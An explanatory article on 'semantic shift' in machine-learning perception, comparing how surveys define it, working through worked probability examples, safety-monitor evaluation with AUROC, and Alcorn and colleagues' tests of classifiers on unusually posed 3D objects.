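# Semantic shift in machine learning: known object categories with unfamiliar attributes or interactions

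## What semantic shift is and how it differs from an unknown category

In machine learning, semantic shift occurs when a perception model encounters objects that differ from those in its training data but still belong to categories it has labels for. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer footage may have to find people in long winter coats, or a driving system trained on thousands of images of upright trucks may encounter one lying on its side across the motorway. "Pedestrian" and "truck" are still the correct labels, but the model may fail to assign them. The problem matters most when a machine acts on what its camera detects, as self-driving cars and drones do, because a wrong label can cause a collision.

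Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues give this definition in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025; preprint 2024), a survey of ways to catch perception failures while a system is running. Other authors use the same phrase for objects of an entirely new category, which is nearly the opposite, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

### How a model learns a fixed list of categories

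An image classifier is a function that turns the pixels of a picture into one score per category, using adjustable numbers called weights, typically millions of them. People first choose the categories and label each training picture with one of them. A training program then runs each picture through the function, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the labelled category's score. After many passes, the function usually picks the right category for new pictures that resemble the training pictures. Because no one gives the program a definition of a truck, the weights come to reflect whatever regularities separate the truck pictures from the rest. These may include wheels at the bottom, a tall box behind a cab and road underneath, whether or not they have much to do with being a truck.

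An object detector assigns categories to parts of a picture. A common design proposes boxes that might contain something, scores each box against every category, and removes low-scoring boxes and duplicates. Unlike a plain classifier, a detector can therefore fail by returning nothing. A semantic segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel.

The list of labels is the model's category set. A well-known example comes from Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 cities. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 categories for labelling the images, but the benchmark uses only 19 because the others were too rare. A "person" is a human who would rely mainly on their legs to move, whether standing or sitting, including babies. The definition doesn't mention clothing. "Truck" includes pickups and attached trailers,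 and its definition doesn't mention whether they are upright. Animals share a leftover label called "dynamic" with luggage and movable bins, and the benchmark excludes it. When Cordts and colleagues trained their baseline models, pixels with such leftover labels had no effect on the weights, so the models would learn nothing from a dog in a training image.

None of this stops the model from answering when the dog turns up later. Most classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that converts the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ categories into positive numbers that add up to one:

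$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these numbers commonly serves as the confidence score. Suppose a model with three categories gives a picture raw scores of 1 for car, 0 for truck and 4 for pedestrian. Softmax turns these into roughly 5%, 2% and 94%. Raw scores of −9, −10 and −6 give the same percentages, because only the gaps between scores matter. So a picture that resembles none of the three categories can still score 94% for pedestrian because it resembles a car or a truck even less. Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax normalises scores, was never designed to give meaningful probabilities, and often produces overconfident predictions. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a segmentation model that had never trained on tigers and labelled one "person" with high confidence.

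### The definition and its two examples

Ferreira and colleagues count an image as semantic shift when its objects fit the model's predefined categories but either have attributes that known members of their category did not have or stand in an uncommon relation to their surroundings. Their example of the first is the summer-trained detector and the winter clothes. The overturned truck is an example of the second. The two conditions can be called "attribute difference" and "rare interaction."

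Unfamiliar attributes and unfamiliar interactions overlap more than the definition suggests. A truck on its side has an unusual relation to the road, but it also has unfamiliar visual attributes, because its roof or underside faces the camera and may look like a large flat panel with no visible wheels.

Both examples are better as illustrations than as evidence. The survey's source for the winter clothes is *It's Not All About Size*, in which Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2018) labelled pedestrians in driving videos for attributes such as hoods, long coats and bags, and compared detectors across attributes and weather. They did not train detectors on summer data and test them on winter data. Their weather comparison also mixes causes, as they acknowledge, because rain both reduces visibility and leads pedestrians to use umbrellas. The source for the truck is a news report, *Autopilot Blamed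 for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck* (Stumpf, 2020), in which the only evidence that the driver-assistance system was on is the driver's own account.

Still, the winter case is easy to construct from real data. According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, its images come from spring, summer and autumn, in daytime and in good or medium weather. For a model trained only on Cityscapes, heavy winter clothing would therefore be an attribute difference.

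The survey sets no threshold for how rare an attribute must be to count as semantic shift, and poor performance on an attribute does not show that it was rare in training. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors, including three variants of the recent YOLOv12, and found them biased against pedestrians with parallel legs, straight elbows or a side-on view, all of which are ordinary ways to stand. A detector can do badly on a pose because the pose is hard to detect (fewer visible limbs, a thinner outline), even when the training data contained many examples of it. Such a failure is not semantic shift, so identifying semantic shift requires knowing what was in the training data.

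### Five ways to spoil one scene

In the survey, semantic shift is one of several "runtime threats", or inputs that can lead a model to an unsafe answer during operation. Suppose a model has the categories car, truck and pedestrian, and its camera shows a delivery truck ahead and a pedestrian at the kerb on a dry summer afternoon.

| Threat | What changes in the scene | Right label available? | Remedy that Ferreira and colleagues discuss |
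|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution error | Nothing unusual. The pedestrian is half hidden by a parked car, as many were in training, and the model misses her | Yes | A monitor that also catches errors on ordinary input |
| Novelty | A dog runs across the road | No | An option to reject the input |
| Corruption | Fog comes in, or the camera develops faulty pixels | Yes | Noise removal, sensor tuning, backup sensors |
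| Semantic shift | The truck lies on its side, or the pedestrian wears a hooded coat down to the ankles | Yes | Features that stay constant, such as faces |
| Adversarial input | Someone sticks a pattern on the truck, computed to make the model miss it | Yes | Defences built for such attacks |

The rows can combine. A January morning may well bring both fog and coats.

The survey calls fog and faulty pixels "covariate shift". In statistics, that term is broader and covers any change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for each input unchanged. By that definition the overturned truck is covariate shift too, and Ferreira and colleagues concede that this reading is possible. "Corruption" is the safer word for damage to the image or viewing conditions that doesn't change the content of the scene.

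### Why a dog is a different problem from an overturned truck

The survey's example of novelty, a dog, goes back to Blum and colleagues, who cut dogs, sheep, sofas and other objects out of Pascal VOC, a general image collection, and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes. The dog counted as an anomaly only because Cityscapes, unlike Pascal VOC, has no dog category. Once a model has been trained on a few thousand labelled dogs, the same dog on the same road becomes routine, while a dog in a raincoat becomes semantic shift.

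Blum and colleagues applied the rule in the other direction too. They also used real photographs of hazards in the road, but removed the sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bike, because Cityscapes already has labels for those. The survey of driving datasets *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes another benchmark, RoadAnomaly21, whose anomalies also fall outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. An overturned truck is not an anomaly under this rule, however strange it looks, so a monitor could do very well on such benchmarks without having been tested on one.

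The practical difference is whether the model has a correct label to give. With the dog, every available label is wrong, so the best a classifier can do is decline to answer. A detector that returns nothing is formally correct, but it has still missed the dog. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, after novelty, a system should not count on recovering by getting a better estimate of the correct label. With the truck, a correct label exists and the model has missed it. A closer look, a second model, or a training set with more wrecks might find it. A less specific label might also be enough. The survey suggests that a system uncertain between "car" and "truck" could fall back on "vehicle". That label and the object's position across the lane are most of the information a driving system needs.

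The dog doesn't belong to any category in the set that people defined, so someone has to add one. The truck needs no new label because its category already exists, but there is a gap in what the model learned from that category's examples.

The distinction between semantic shift and novelty is only as clear as the category definitions. Cityscapes labels wheelchair users as "rider", along with cyclists and people on horses, so "person" would be an error there. It also has a label for caravans, but the benchmark leaves it out, so a caravan is novel to a model with the 19 benchmark categories even though caravans are not unusual. Vision-language models, which train on images together with text and can describe pictures or answer questions about them, make the list of categories less fixed, since a user can often add "dog" by typing it. This helps with novelty but does much less for the truck,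 whose label was already on the list.

### Would a second sensor help?

The survey groups threatening inputs by whether similar methods can detect or mitigate them. Its only reason for separating semantic shift from corruption is therefore the claim that denoising and backup sensors cannot handle semantic shift.

The claim looks right for denoising, because the picture of the overturned truck is already sharp and has no noise to remove. It also holds for a backup sensor, if that means only a spare. If a working camera replaces a broken one, the same model receives a clear image of the truck and produces the same result.

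Lidar can detect an object without identifying its category, because it measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The roof of an overturned truck reflects light like any other surface. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs $30^2/(2 \times 7)$, or about 64 metres, to stop. If its lidar detects a large stationary object in the lane at 120 metres, the car can brake in time without classifying the object as a truck. The survey describes this kind of rule for an industrial robot, which compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. It also covers a method that checks a segmentation model's output against lidar points, and calls such cross-checks very powerful for tasks with a geometrical component.

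Ferreira and colleagues also explain why the rule does not transfer neatly to a car. A laser cannot tell pedestrians from moving vehicles, an emergency braking system should treat the two differently, and a car that stopped for every sensed object would be close to useless. Ranging therefore helps more with some obstacles than with others. It is enough for a truck across the lane, because the car should brake for anything blocking its path. But a figure in a long coat at the kerb is a reason to slow down only if it is a person who might step out, and distance alone does not reveal that.

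The claim is therefore too strong. A second sensor will not supply the missing label, but it can sometimes make it unnecessary, mostly when the object is already in the way.

The survey also suggests looking for attributes that stay the same across environments, such as detecting faces instead of whole bodies when clothing changes. It presents this idea as promising, but takes it from work that was not about monitoring. Winter is a difficult case for face detection. Rasouli and colleagues chose hoods and caps as attributes partly because they hide the face, and about as many pedestrians in their videos faced away from the camera as toward it.

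### Familiar input, correct answers and AUROC

A safety monitor checks a model during operation and triggers a protective action, such as braking or handing control to a human, when the model's output should not be trusted. Researchers disagree about what the monitor should detect.

In much of the research, monitors check for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong target. They proposed detecting out-of-model-scope inputs instead, which are inputs that the particular model in use gets wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) writes this condition as $f(x) \neq \Omega(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. Even training pictures can be out of scope, since models rarely get all of them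 right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the point that a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

An object from an unknown category is always out of scope for a classifier because none of the classifier's labels is correct, whereas semantic shift is out of scope only when the model makes an error. For example, a pedestrian in a ski suit is unfamiliar, but this is harmless if the detector still finds the pedestrian.

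The choice of target can change a monitor's measured quality. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The example below shows how much the choice matters, using one monitor's alarm scores for five invented images.

| Image | Alarm score | Unfamiliar? | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
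| Empty street | 0.1 | No | No |
| Pedestrian half behind a parked car | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Busy junction | 0.4 | No | No |
| Pedestrian in a long winter coat | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Overturned truck | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

If "bad" means unfamiliar, the bad images are the coat and the truck. Each scores higher than all three of the others, so the monitor ranks all six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 1. If "bad" means that the model is wrong, the bad images are the half-hidden pedestrian and the truck. With the same alarm scores, the truck scores higher than all three of the others, but the half-hidden pedestrian scores higher than only the empty street. The monitor therefore ranks four of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.67.

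AUROC also doesn't account for how common bad inputs are. One Fishyscapes test set has about 45 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion ordinary ones, and Blum and colleagues rejected AUROC-style measures because of this imbalance. A monitor that flagged 95% of the anomalous pixels and only 5% of the ordinary ones would have an AUROC of roughly 0.95 or better, but it would raise about 43 million correct alarms and 90 million false ones. The ratio would be worse on real roads, where anomalies such as overturned trucks are much rarer than one in forty.

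## How definitions and probability theory place it

Ferreira and colleagues would count a pedestrian in a long winter coat as an example of semantic shift for a detector trained on summer footage. Most other researchers who write about out-of-distribution inputs would classify her as covariate shift, and some would not call her out-of-distribution. The choice of definition affects which images go into a test set and whether flagging her counts as correct or as an error.

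### Definitions that reserve the term for new categories

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky explain in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) that shifts are usually divided by label. Covariate shift is "label-preserving" and involves only categories from training, while semantic shift is "label-altering" and involves only new ones. They write the condition for semantic shift as $Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$, meaning that the training labels $Y_{tr}$ and the test labels $Y_{te}$ do not overlap. An unfamiliar coat doesn't change the label "pedestrian", so a woman wearing one falls under covariate shift. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) used "semantic shift" in the same sense when they named *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, a test set of pictures of categories that a model had not trained on.

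In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction. Semantic shift means that "new classes appear in the test data". Under covariate shift, the classes are familiar but "their visual characteristics differ" because of factors such as lighting, style or quality. They treat every image of a known category as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. Under this rule, a monitor that flags the woman in the coat raises a false alarm, even if the detector has missed her.

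Other definitions depend on $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label $Y$ given an image $X$. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the images but not in this probability, and semantic shift as a change in the "relationship between the input and the target variables". Its example of covariate shift is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, shown to a model trained on dogs in front of grass. The raincoat is an attribute difference, so the winter pedestrian is also a case of covariate shift under this definition. The paper's example of semantic shift is a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, which is novelty.

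*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives two inconsistent definitions of semantic shift. The first is a change in $P(C \mid X)$, where $C$ is the label, while the distribution of images $P(X)$ stays the same. The second is when "new categories are encountered", such as a bicycle in front of a system that has learned only cars. But the bicycle also changes the distribution of images, because no training image showed one, so this example fails the first definition. The winter pedestrian is not semantic shift under either definition, because coats change the images without adding a new category.

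### Surveys whose examples don't match their formulas

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, describe something very close to attribute difference but don't use that term. They list three kinds of OOD input: an unseen category, such as a kangaroo for a model trained on city traffic; a known object with "previously unseen characteristics", such as a vehicle with a large bullbar; and a change of appearance due to lighting or weather. The winter pedestrian clearly belongs to the second kind.

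The paper then sorts all shifts into two groups, neither of which clearly includes the bullbar. It defines semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, "often introducing new categories or altering existing ones", and covariate shift as distortions of the input, such as corruption or changes of style. A bullbar isn't a distortion. It might "alter" the category of vehicles, but the paper's only example of semantic shift is a new category. The paper also pairs covariate shift with the detection of anomalous inputs and calls the bullbar "anomalous", which suggests covariate shift instead.

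*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides semantic shift into label shift and concept shift. In label shift, the proportions of the categories $p(y)$ change while how each category looks, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. In concept shift, the images stay the same but people redefine a label. A pedestrian in winter clothes fits neither definition, because the coat changes how pedestrians look and nobody has redefined "pedestrian". Under these formulas, the change is covariate shift. Yet the paper's list of causes of semantic shift begins with properties and "interactions not accounted for during design", and its example is a set of objects in orientations the designers had not planned for. An overturned truck therefore counts as semantic shift under the list, even though the formulas make it covariate shift.

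*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) put changes in an object's size and physical characteristics under "distributional shifts", together with changes in contrast and brightness. Semantic shift became a separate category only in the group's later survey.

### A formula for the survey's definition

Ferreira and colleagues give a verbal definition of semantic shift. The formula below is a reconstruction of what that definition implies and does not appear in their survey.

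Think of a picture as the result of three random draws. The first settles the category $y$, for example pedestrian. The second settles the attributes $a$ of the object (clothes, colour, pose) and its relations $r$ to the road and to other objects, with odds that depend on the category. In the third, the light, the weather and the camera turn this scene into an image $x$. The probability of getting a particular image, given that the object is a pedestrian, is then a sum over every way in which a pedestrian can be dressed and placed:

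$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_{a,r} p(x \mid y,a,r)\; p(a,r \mid y)$$

Each kind of change affects a different part of the process.

| Part that changes | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y)$, which now allows categories outside the set | A dog on the road | Novelty |
| $p(y)$, within the set | Twice as many trucks, all of them ordinary | Label shift |
| $p(a,r \mid y)$ | Pedestrians in long coats, a truck on its side | Semantic shift |
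| $p(x \mid y,a,r)$ | Fog, faulty pixels | Corruption |

An unfamiliar attribute such as a coat changes which scenes occur, while fog changes how a scene turns into pixels. Adversarial inputs fit this scheme badly. An adversarial sticker on a truck is an attribute, but the attacker computed it using the model's weights, which the formula does not include.

Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption, that hidden causes produce both an object's attributes and its image, but they divide the attributes differently. Semantic attributes $Y_S$ determine the category, while covariate attributes $Y_C$ can vary without changing it. $Y_C$ includes clothing, orientation and surroundings as well as darkness and sensor noise, so this division puts semantic shift and corruption in the same group. Their covariate-shift tests include ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and artificial weather to photographs,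 and Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto other backgrounds. An average over the two therefore mixes corruption with a change of surroundings.

Their reason for this division is that training teaches a classifier to tell semantic attributes apart and to ignore covariate ones. That is the goal of training, but not always its result. A detector learns to ignore clothing only to the extent that clothing varied in the training pictures. If nearly every pedestrian had visible legs, then visible legs were good evidence of a pedestrian, and training would have favored using them. Under the label definition, visible legs would be a covariate attribute, but they may help to decide the category in the trained model.

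Wang and colleagues also compare the distributions of $Y_S$ and $Y_C$ separately, which can hide a rare interaction. Suppose half of the training pictures show trucks on roads and half show boats on water, while the test pictures are split equally between trucks in water and boats on roads. The shares of trucks, boats, roads and water are the same as before, so neither distribution has changed, even though every test picture shows a combination absent from training. The reconstructed formula does capture the change, because $p(a,r \mid y)$ gives the probability of water for trucks specifically. Wang and colleagues say that there is "no uniquely optimal framing", and theirs serves its main purpose of separating novelty from everything else.

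### How recall can collapse while the model stays the same

Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that a detector finds. Take a detector with a recall of 0.95 for people in summer clothing and 0.60 for people in winter clothing (these figures, like all those in the examples below, are invented). The test data come from the same source as the training data, and 98% of the pedestrians in them wear summer clothing. The overall recall is

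$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.943$$

In January, 90% of pedestrians wear winter clothing, and the overall recall becomes

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.635$$

The detector now misses 365 of every 1,000 pedestrians, up from 57, although its weights and its detection rate for pedestrians in each kind of clothing are unchanged. The increase is due entirely to the change in $p(a,r \mid y)$.

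The first figure is almost no help in predicting the second. If the detector had missed every person in winter clothing, its overall recall on the test data would still have been 0.931. Splitting the result by clothing would help, but a test set with 1,000 pedestrians contains only 20 in winter clothing. If the detector finds 12 of them, its true recall for that group could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8.

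Corruption such as fog lowers recall for each kind of clothing but does not change the share of people wearing each kind. Someone who records recall separately for each group can therefore distinguish corruption from a change in clothing, and can forecast the January figure from a count of coats. The forecast needs a measured recall for every group, so it cannot account for ankle-length coats if nobody in the test data wore one. The groups also have to be narrow enough. "Winter clothing" covers both short jackets and ankle-length coats, and if more people wear the long ones in the coldest weeks, the group's recall of 0.60 will fall.

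### When semantic shift is covariate shift, and when it isn't

Whether semantic shift is a case of covariate shift, as Ferreira and colleagues allow, depends on whether the image settles the category. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an image is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all categories. Suppose a picture is so clear that it could only show a pedestrian. Then every other category contributes zero to the sum, and the fraction equals 1 however many pedestrians wear coats. The images have changed and the right label for each of them hasn't, which is covariate shift exactly.

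Now suppose the image is less clear, and a camera sees a dark, narrow, upright shape far down the road that could be a post or a person in a long coat. Posts and pedestrians are equally common along this road. At that distance, 10% of posts and 20% of people in long coats look like this, and nobody in summer clothing does. The share of pedestrians in long coats rises from 2% in the training data to 90% in January.

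| | Training data | January |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in long coats | 2% | 90% |
| Chance that a pedestrian looks like the dark shape | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| Chance that a post looks like the dark shape | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the dark shape is a pedestrian | 4% | 64% |

The same pixels that almost certainly showed a post in the training data more often show a pedestrian in January. This is no longer covariate shift, because $p(y \mid x)$ has changed. Ferreira and colleagues class semantic shift under "distributional shift", which they say requires the label-generating mechanism to stay the same. In one sense it does, since anyone who walked up to the shape would label it by the same rule as before. But if the mechanism means the probability of a label given an image, their condition fails for the distant coat.

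The two cases call for different remedies. A single detector could classify the clear picture correctly in both seasons, so a miss in January means the model failed to learn something it could have learned. For the distant shape, no detector that sees only this image can give the best answer in both seasons. A model that had learned the summer data perfectly would answer "post" with 96% confidence and would be wrong about 64% of such shapes in January. More summer footage would only confirm its answer. It needs information from outside the image, such as the date or the temperature, or another image taken from closer up.

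*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) treats the general problem, in which the proportions of some hidden subgroup change between training and use. It examines two standard corrections, one for covariate shift, which assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same, and one for label shift, which assumes that $p(x \mid y)$ has. The paper derives the error under each correction and finds that neither eliminates it when the subgroup proportions have changed. For the dark shape, the covariate shift correction would keep the probability of a pedestrian at 4%. The label shift correction would adjust only for a change in how common pedestrians are, and since that hasn't changed, it would also leave the probability at 4%.

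This also produces an odd result under Tamang and colleagues' definition. A pedestrian in a long coat who stands close to the camera counts as covariate shift, as does the dog in a raincoat in their example. The same pedestrian at a distance counts as semantic shift because $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed, even though she does not belong to a new category.

### One image has no distribution

All of these formulas compare one collection of images with another, but a safety monitor has to judge individual images. Yang and colleagues write such a detector as a score $s(x)$ for a single image, which counts as OOD if its score falls below a threshold. Ferreira and colleagues define distributional shift by comparing the distribution of inputs in use with that in training, but they define a semantic shift threat as a kind of image.

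The difference matters because rare things also happen without a shift. If 2% of the training pedestrians wore winter clothing, one coat doesn't prove that the season has changed. Suppose a monitor initially gives a change of season a 1% chance. Winter clothing is 45 times as likely after the change as before it (90% against 2%), so the first coat raises the chance to about 31%. A second coat, on an unrelated pedestrian, raises it to about 95%. A monitor can therefore recognise a shift with some confidence after a handful of people, and an operator could then withdraw a fleet of cars or switch to another model. But the car has to detect the first pedestrian before the monitor has enough evidence to recognise the shift.

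For a single image, the nearest equivalent is to ask whether its attributes and relations were rare in training for its category, meaning that $p_{train}(a,r \mid y)$ is below some small number $\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult, and the probability also depends on how detailed the description is. "Wears a coat" may apply to one training pedestrian in fifty, while "wears a green coat with the hood up and carries a ladder" may apply to none. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. A training set with 100,000 pedestrians can include fewer than 10% of them, so a monitor that flagged every unseen combination could flag people in ordinary clothes.

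A sensible list would contain only the attributes that affect the detector's output. It would probably include hidden legs but not green cloth. But which attributes affect the output depends on what a particular model has learned, so two detectors with the same training data could need different lists.

### How finely the labels are cut

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues illustrates a "novel class" with a model that can identify dogs but fails on a type of dog that was missing from its training data. This is novelty if the model's labels are breeds, but if its label is "dog", the correct label is available and the unfamiliar breed is an attribute difference, which would make it semantic shift under the group's later definition. In the formula, breed is part of $y$ in the first case and part of $a$ in the second. The example also fits a second heading in the 2021 paper, since a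 new breed differs in size and physical characteristics.

In traffic data, a tractor is novel to a model with the categories car, truck and pedestrian, but to a model with the categories vehicle and pedestrian it is a vehicle with unusual attributes. A team that merges "car" and "truck" into "vehicle" therefore reclassifies some novel objects as semantic shift without changing the images. Counts of failures due to novelty and to semantic shift depend on the list of labels, so they are not comparable between datasets with different lists.

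The list of training categories doesn't always settle whether an object's category is new. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only categories are "dog" and "vehicle". Because dogs are the only animals it has seen, it may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat then belongs to a new category according to the list, but it is an unusual member of a category the model has learned. Yang and colleagues call such cases "semantically-grounded covariate shifts" and compare them to training data in which one subgroup dominates a category. Vaze and colleagues similarly criticize most benchmarks for new categories for not considering how the meaning of the training categories is defined.

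Yang and colleagues wanted a test set with no such borderline cases, and the effort it took shows how common they are. They started with ImageNet-21K, which arranges roughly 21,000 categories in a tree of concepts. Many image classifiers train on 1,000 of these categories. The team first removed every candidate that was above or below one of those 1,000 in the tree, as "frozen dessert" is above "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because the tree does not connect pairs such as "herbivore" and "cattle". To deal with cases like the cat, they found the common ancestor of every pair of training categories and widened each category to the level just below such an ancestor, so that "dog" might become "animal". They then spent 20 hours choosing categories by hand and another 6 checking images. The final set has 637 categories and 31,807 images.

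This gives a clean test of novelty, but only by excluding objects on the border between novelty and semantic shift. A driving system will meet many such objects, including tractors, mobility scooters and people on stilts.

### Attribute or interaction?

The formula puts attributes and relations into a single term, $p(a,r \mid y)$, so an overturned truck is semantic shift whichever of the two makes it unusual. To separate the two forms, one can split the term:

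$$p(a,r \mid y) = p(a \mid y)\; p(r \mid a,y)$$

A pure attribute difference changes the first factor, while a pure rare interaction changes only the second. The overturned truck is unusual in both respects. A truck driving the wrong way down a motorway is a much purer example of a rare interaction, because it looks like any oncoming truck and only its position in the lanes is wrong.

The split also depends on what counts as an object. Rasouli and colleagues treated bags as attributes of the pedestrians who carried them. In a dataset with a separate category for suitcases, a woman with an enormous suitcase would instead be a person in a relation to another object, even though the picture is the same. As with dog breeds, the answer depends on how people chose to define the labels.

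Orientation adds a further complication because either the camera or the object can be turned. In Hodge and colleagues' example, objects appear at a new angle because someone changed the camera angle. Similarly, a camera that had slipped sideways on its mount would show an upright truck lying on its side, with much the same pixels for the truck as a real accident would produce. But the road would also be on its side, so the relation between truck and road would be normal. In the formula, the slipped camera changes $p(x \mid y,a,r)$ and counts as corruption, which rotating the image would repair. Rotating an image of a truck that had really overturned would not restore a normal scene, because the road would then be on its side.

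An experimenter can separate the two forms by changing one and holding the other fixed. One test image could show a truck on its side against a plain grey background, which keeps the unfamiliar view but removes the road. Another could show an upright truck in the middle of a lake, where only the surroundings are unfamiliar. If a detector finds the second truck but misses the first, the unfamiliar view is probably why it has trouble with the overturned truck.

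## Controlled tests with changed attributes

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran a large-scale test of an image classifier on unusual views of familiar objects. They placed 3D computer models of objects such as buses and fire engines on a uniform grey background and turned them to random angles. For half of the objects, the classifier was wrong about 97% of the time or more.

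### Thirty objects in random poses

The classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network trained on photographs to recognise the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that the classifier recognised with high confidence. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a trailer truck, and ten were other street objects, such as a traffic light and a park bench.

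The team first checked that the classifier could recognise computer-generated images. Each object stood upright at three distances while the program turned it in steps of 30 degrees, which gave 36 ordinary views per object. The classifier named 83.23% of these correctly, compared with 77.45% of real ImageNet photographs. The first figure is slightly inflated because the team had picked objects the classifier recognised well, but it shows that computer graphics alone did not prevent recognition.

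Then the program chose poses at random, drawing yaw (turning around the vertical axis), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways) from the full circle. It also drew a random position, including the distance from the camera, and only the centre of the object had to stay in the picture. Accuracy for the median object fell to 3.09%.

Orientation doesn't explain all of this fall. Some random positions made the object tiny or pushed part of it out of the frame, and the correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera. A second test separates the causes better. For each object, the team took 100 random poses in which the classifier had named it correctly, then replaced one of the six numbers that describe the pose with 100 new random values, keeping the other five fixed.

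| What changed | Changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Position, sideways | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Position, up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

All figures are medians. Rotation alone was enough to cause most of the errors, since a random change of pitch or roll made the classifier fail about four times out of five. The classifier made far fewer errors on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side.

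The small angles in the last column were measured from the few random poses that the classifier happened to get right, and many of those may have been close to the limit of what it could recognise. The 8 degrees is also the smallest change that caused an error from a given start, so it is not typical of the tilts that cause errors. It therefore doesn't mean that a school bus seen upright from the front becomes unrecognisable when it tilts by 8 degrees.

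Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random sampling in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between any two settings, and they concluded that lighting would not alter the result. That conclusion holds for this experiment, but the comparison is weak evidence about lighting in general because accuracy was already close to zero and could not fall much further.

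### Random sampling, deliberate search and the road

Random sampling measures how much of a defined range of poses the classifier classifies correctly. The team also searched deliberately for failures. For each object, they listed the 50 most common wrong labels and tried to find a pose that would produce each one. One method repeatedly adjusted the pose in the direction that raised the probability of the chosen wrong label. It succeeded in 92% of attempts for the median object and label, compared with 78% for a method that repeatedly tried random poses.

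A successful search proves that there is a pose the classifier gets wrong and that it can be found, but not that such poses are common. A classifier could be right about 999 of every 1,000 poses, and a good search would still find the one it gets wrong.

Neither number measures the failure rate on the road, because random sampling gives a bus balanced on its front bumper the same weight as a bus on its wheels. Real trucks are nearly always upright, and one that has crashed usually comes to rest on a side or on its roof. In the reconstructed formula, the experiment replaces $p(a,r \mid y)$, the probability of meeting each kind of scene, with a uniform distribution, which doesn't match real streets.

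Suppose that one truck in 10,000 is in a random pose, and that the recognition rates are 83.23% for upright poses and 3.09% for random ones. Overall accuracy would then be 83.22%, a drop too small to reveal the problem. The lower rate would matter more to a driver approaching that one truck, but it wouldn't be quite the right rate either, because a car's vision system would capture the truck in many frames and from changing distances, and wouldn't need to tell a minivan from a minibus or a police van, as the ImageNet labels require.

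The errors also occur with real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 pictures from the internet that the classifier had mislabelled, five for each object, and reproduced their poses with the computer models. The classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the reproductions of photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's. This confirms that such poses exist outside the simulation, but the test cannot measure how often they occur because the team started from known failures.

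These failures count as semantic shift only if the poses were rare in training. Alcorn and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the errors. ImageNet may mostly show common poses, because people favour certain views when they take photographs, or the networks may fail on even slight changes to poses in the training data. A search for the training pictures most similar to the failures gave some support to the first reason, but both can be true.

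### Whether other models fail on the same poses

Alcorn and colleagues then tested other models on the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, using 1,350 poses for each object. Two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of them, respectively. The team presents this as evidence that poses misclassified by one model are also misclassified by others.

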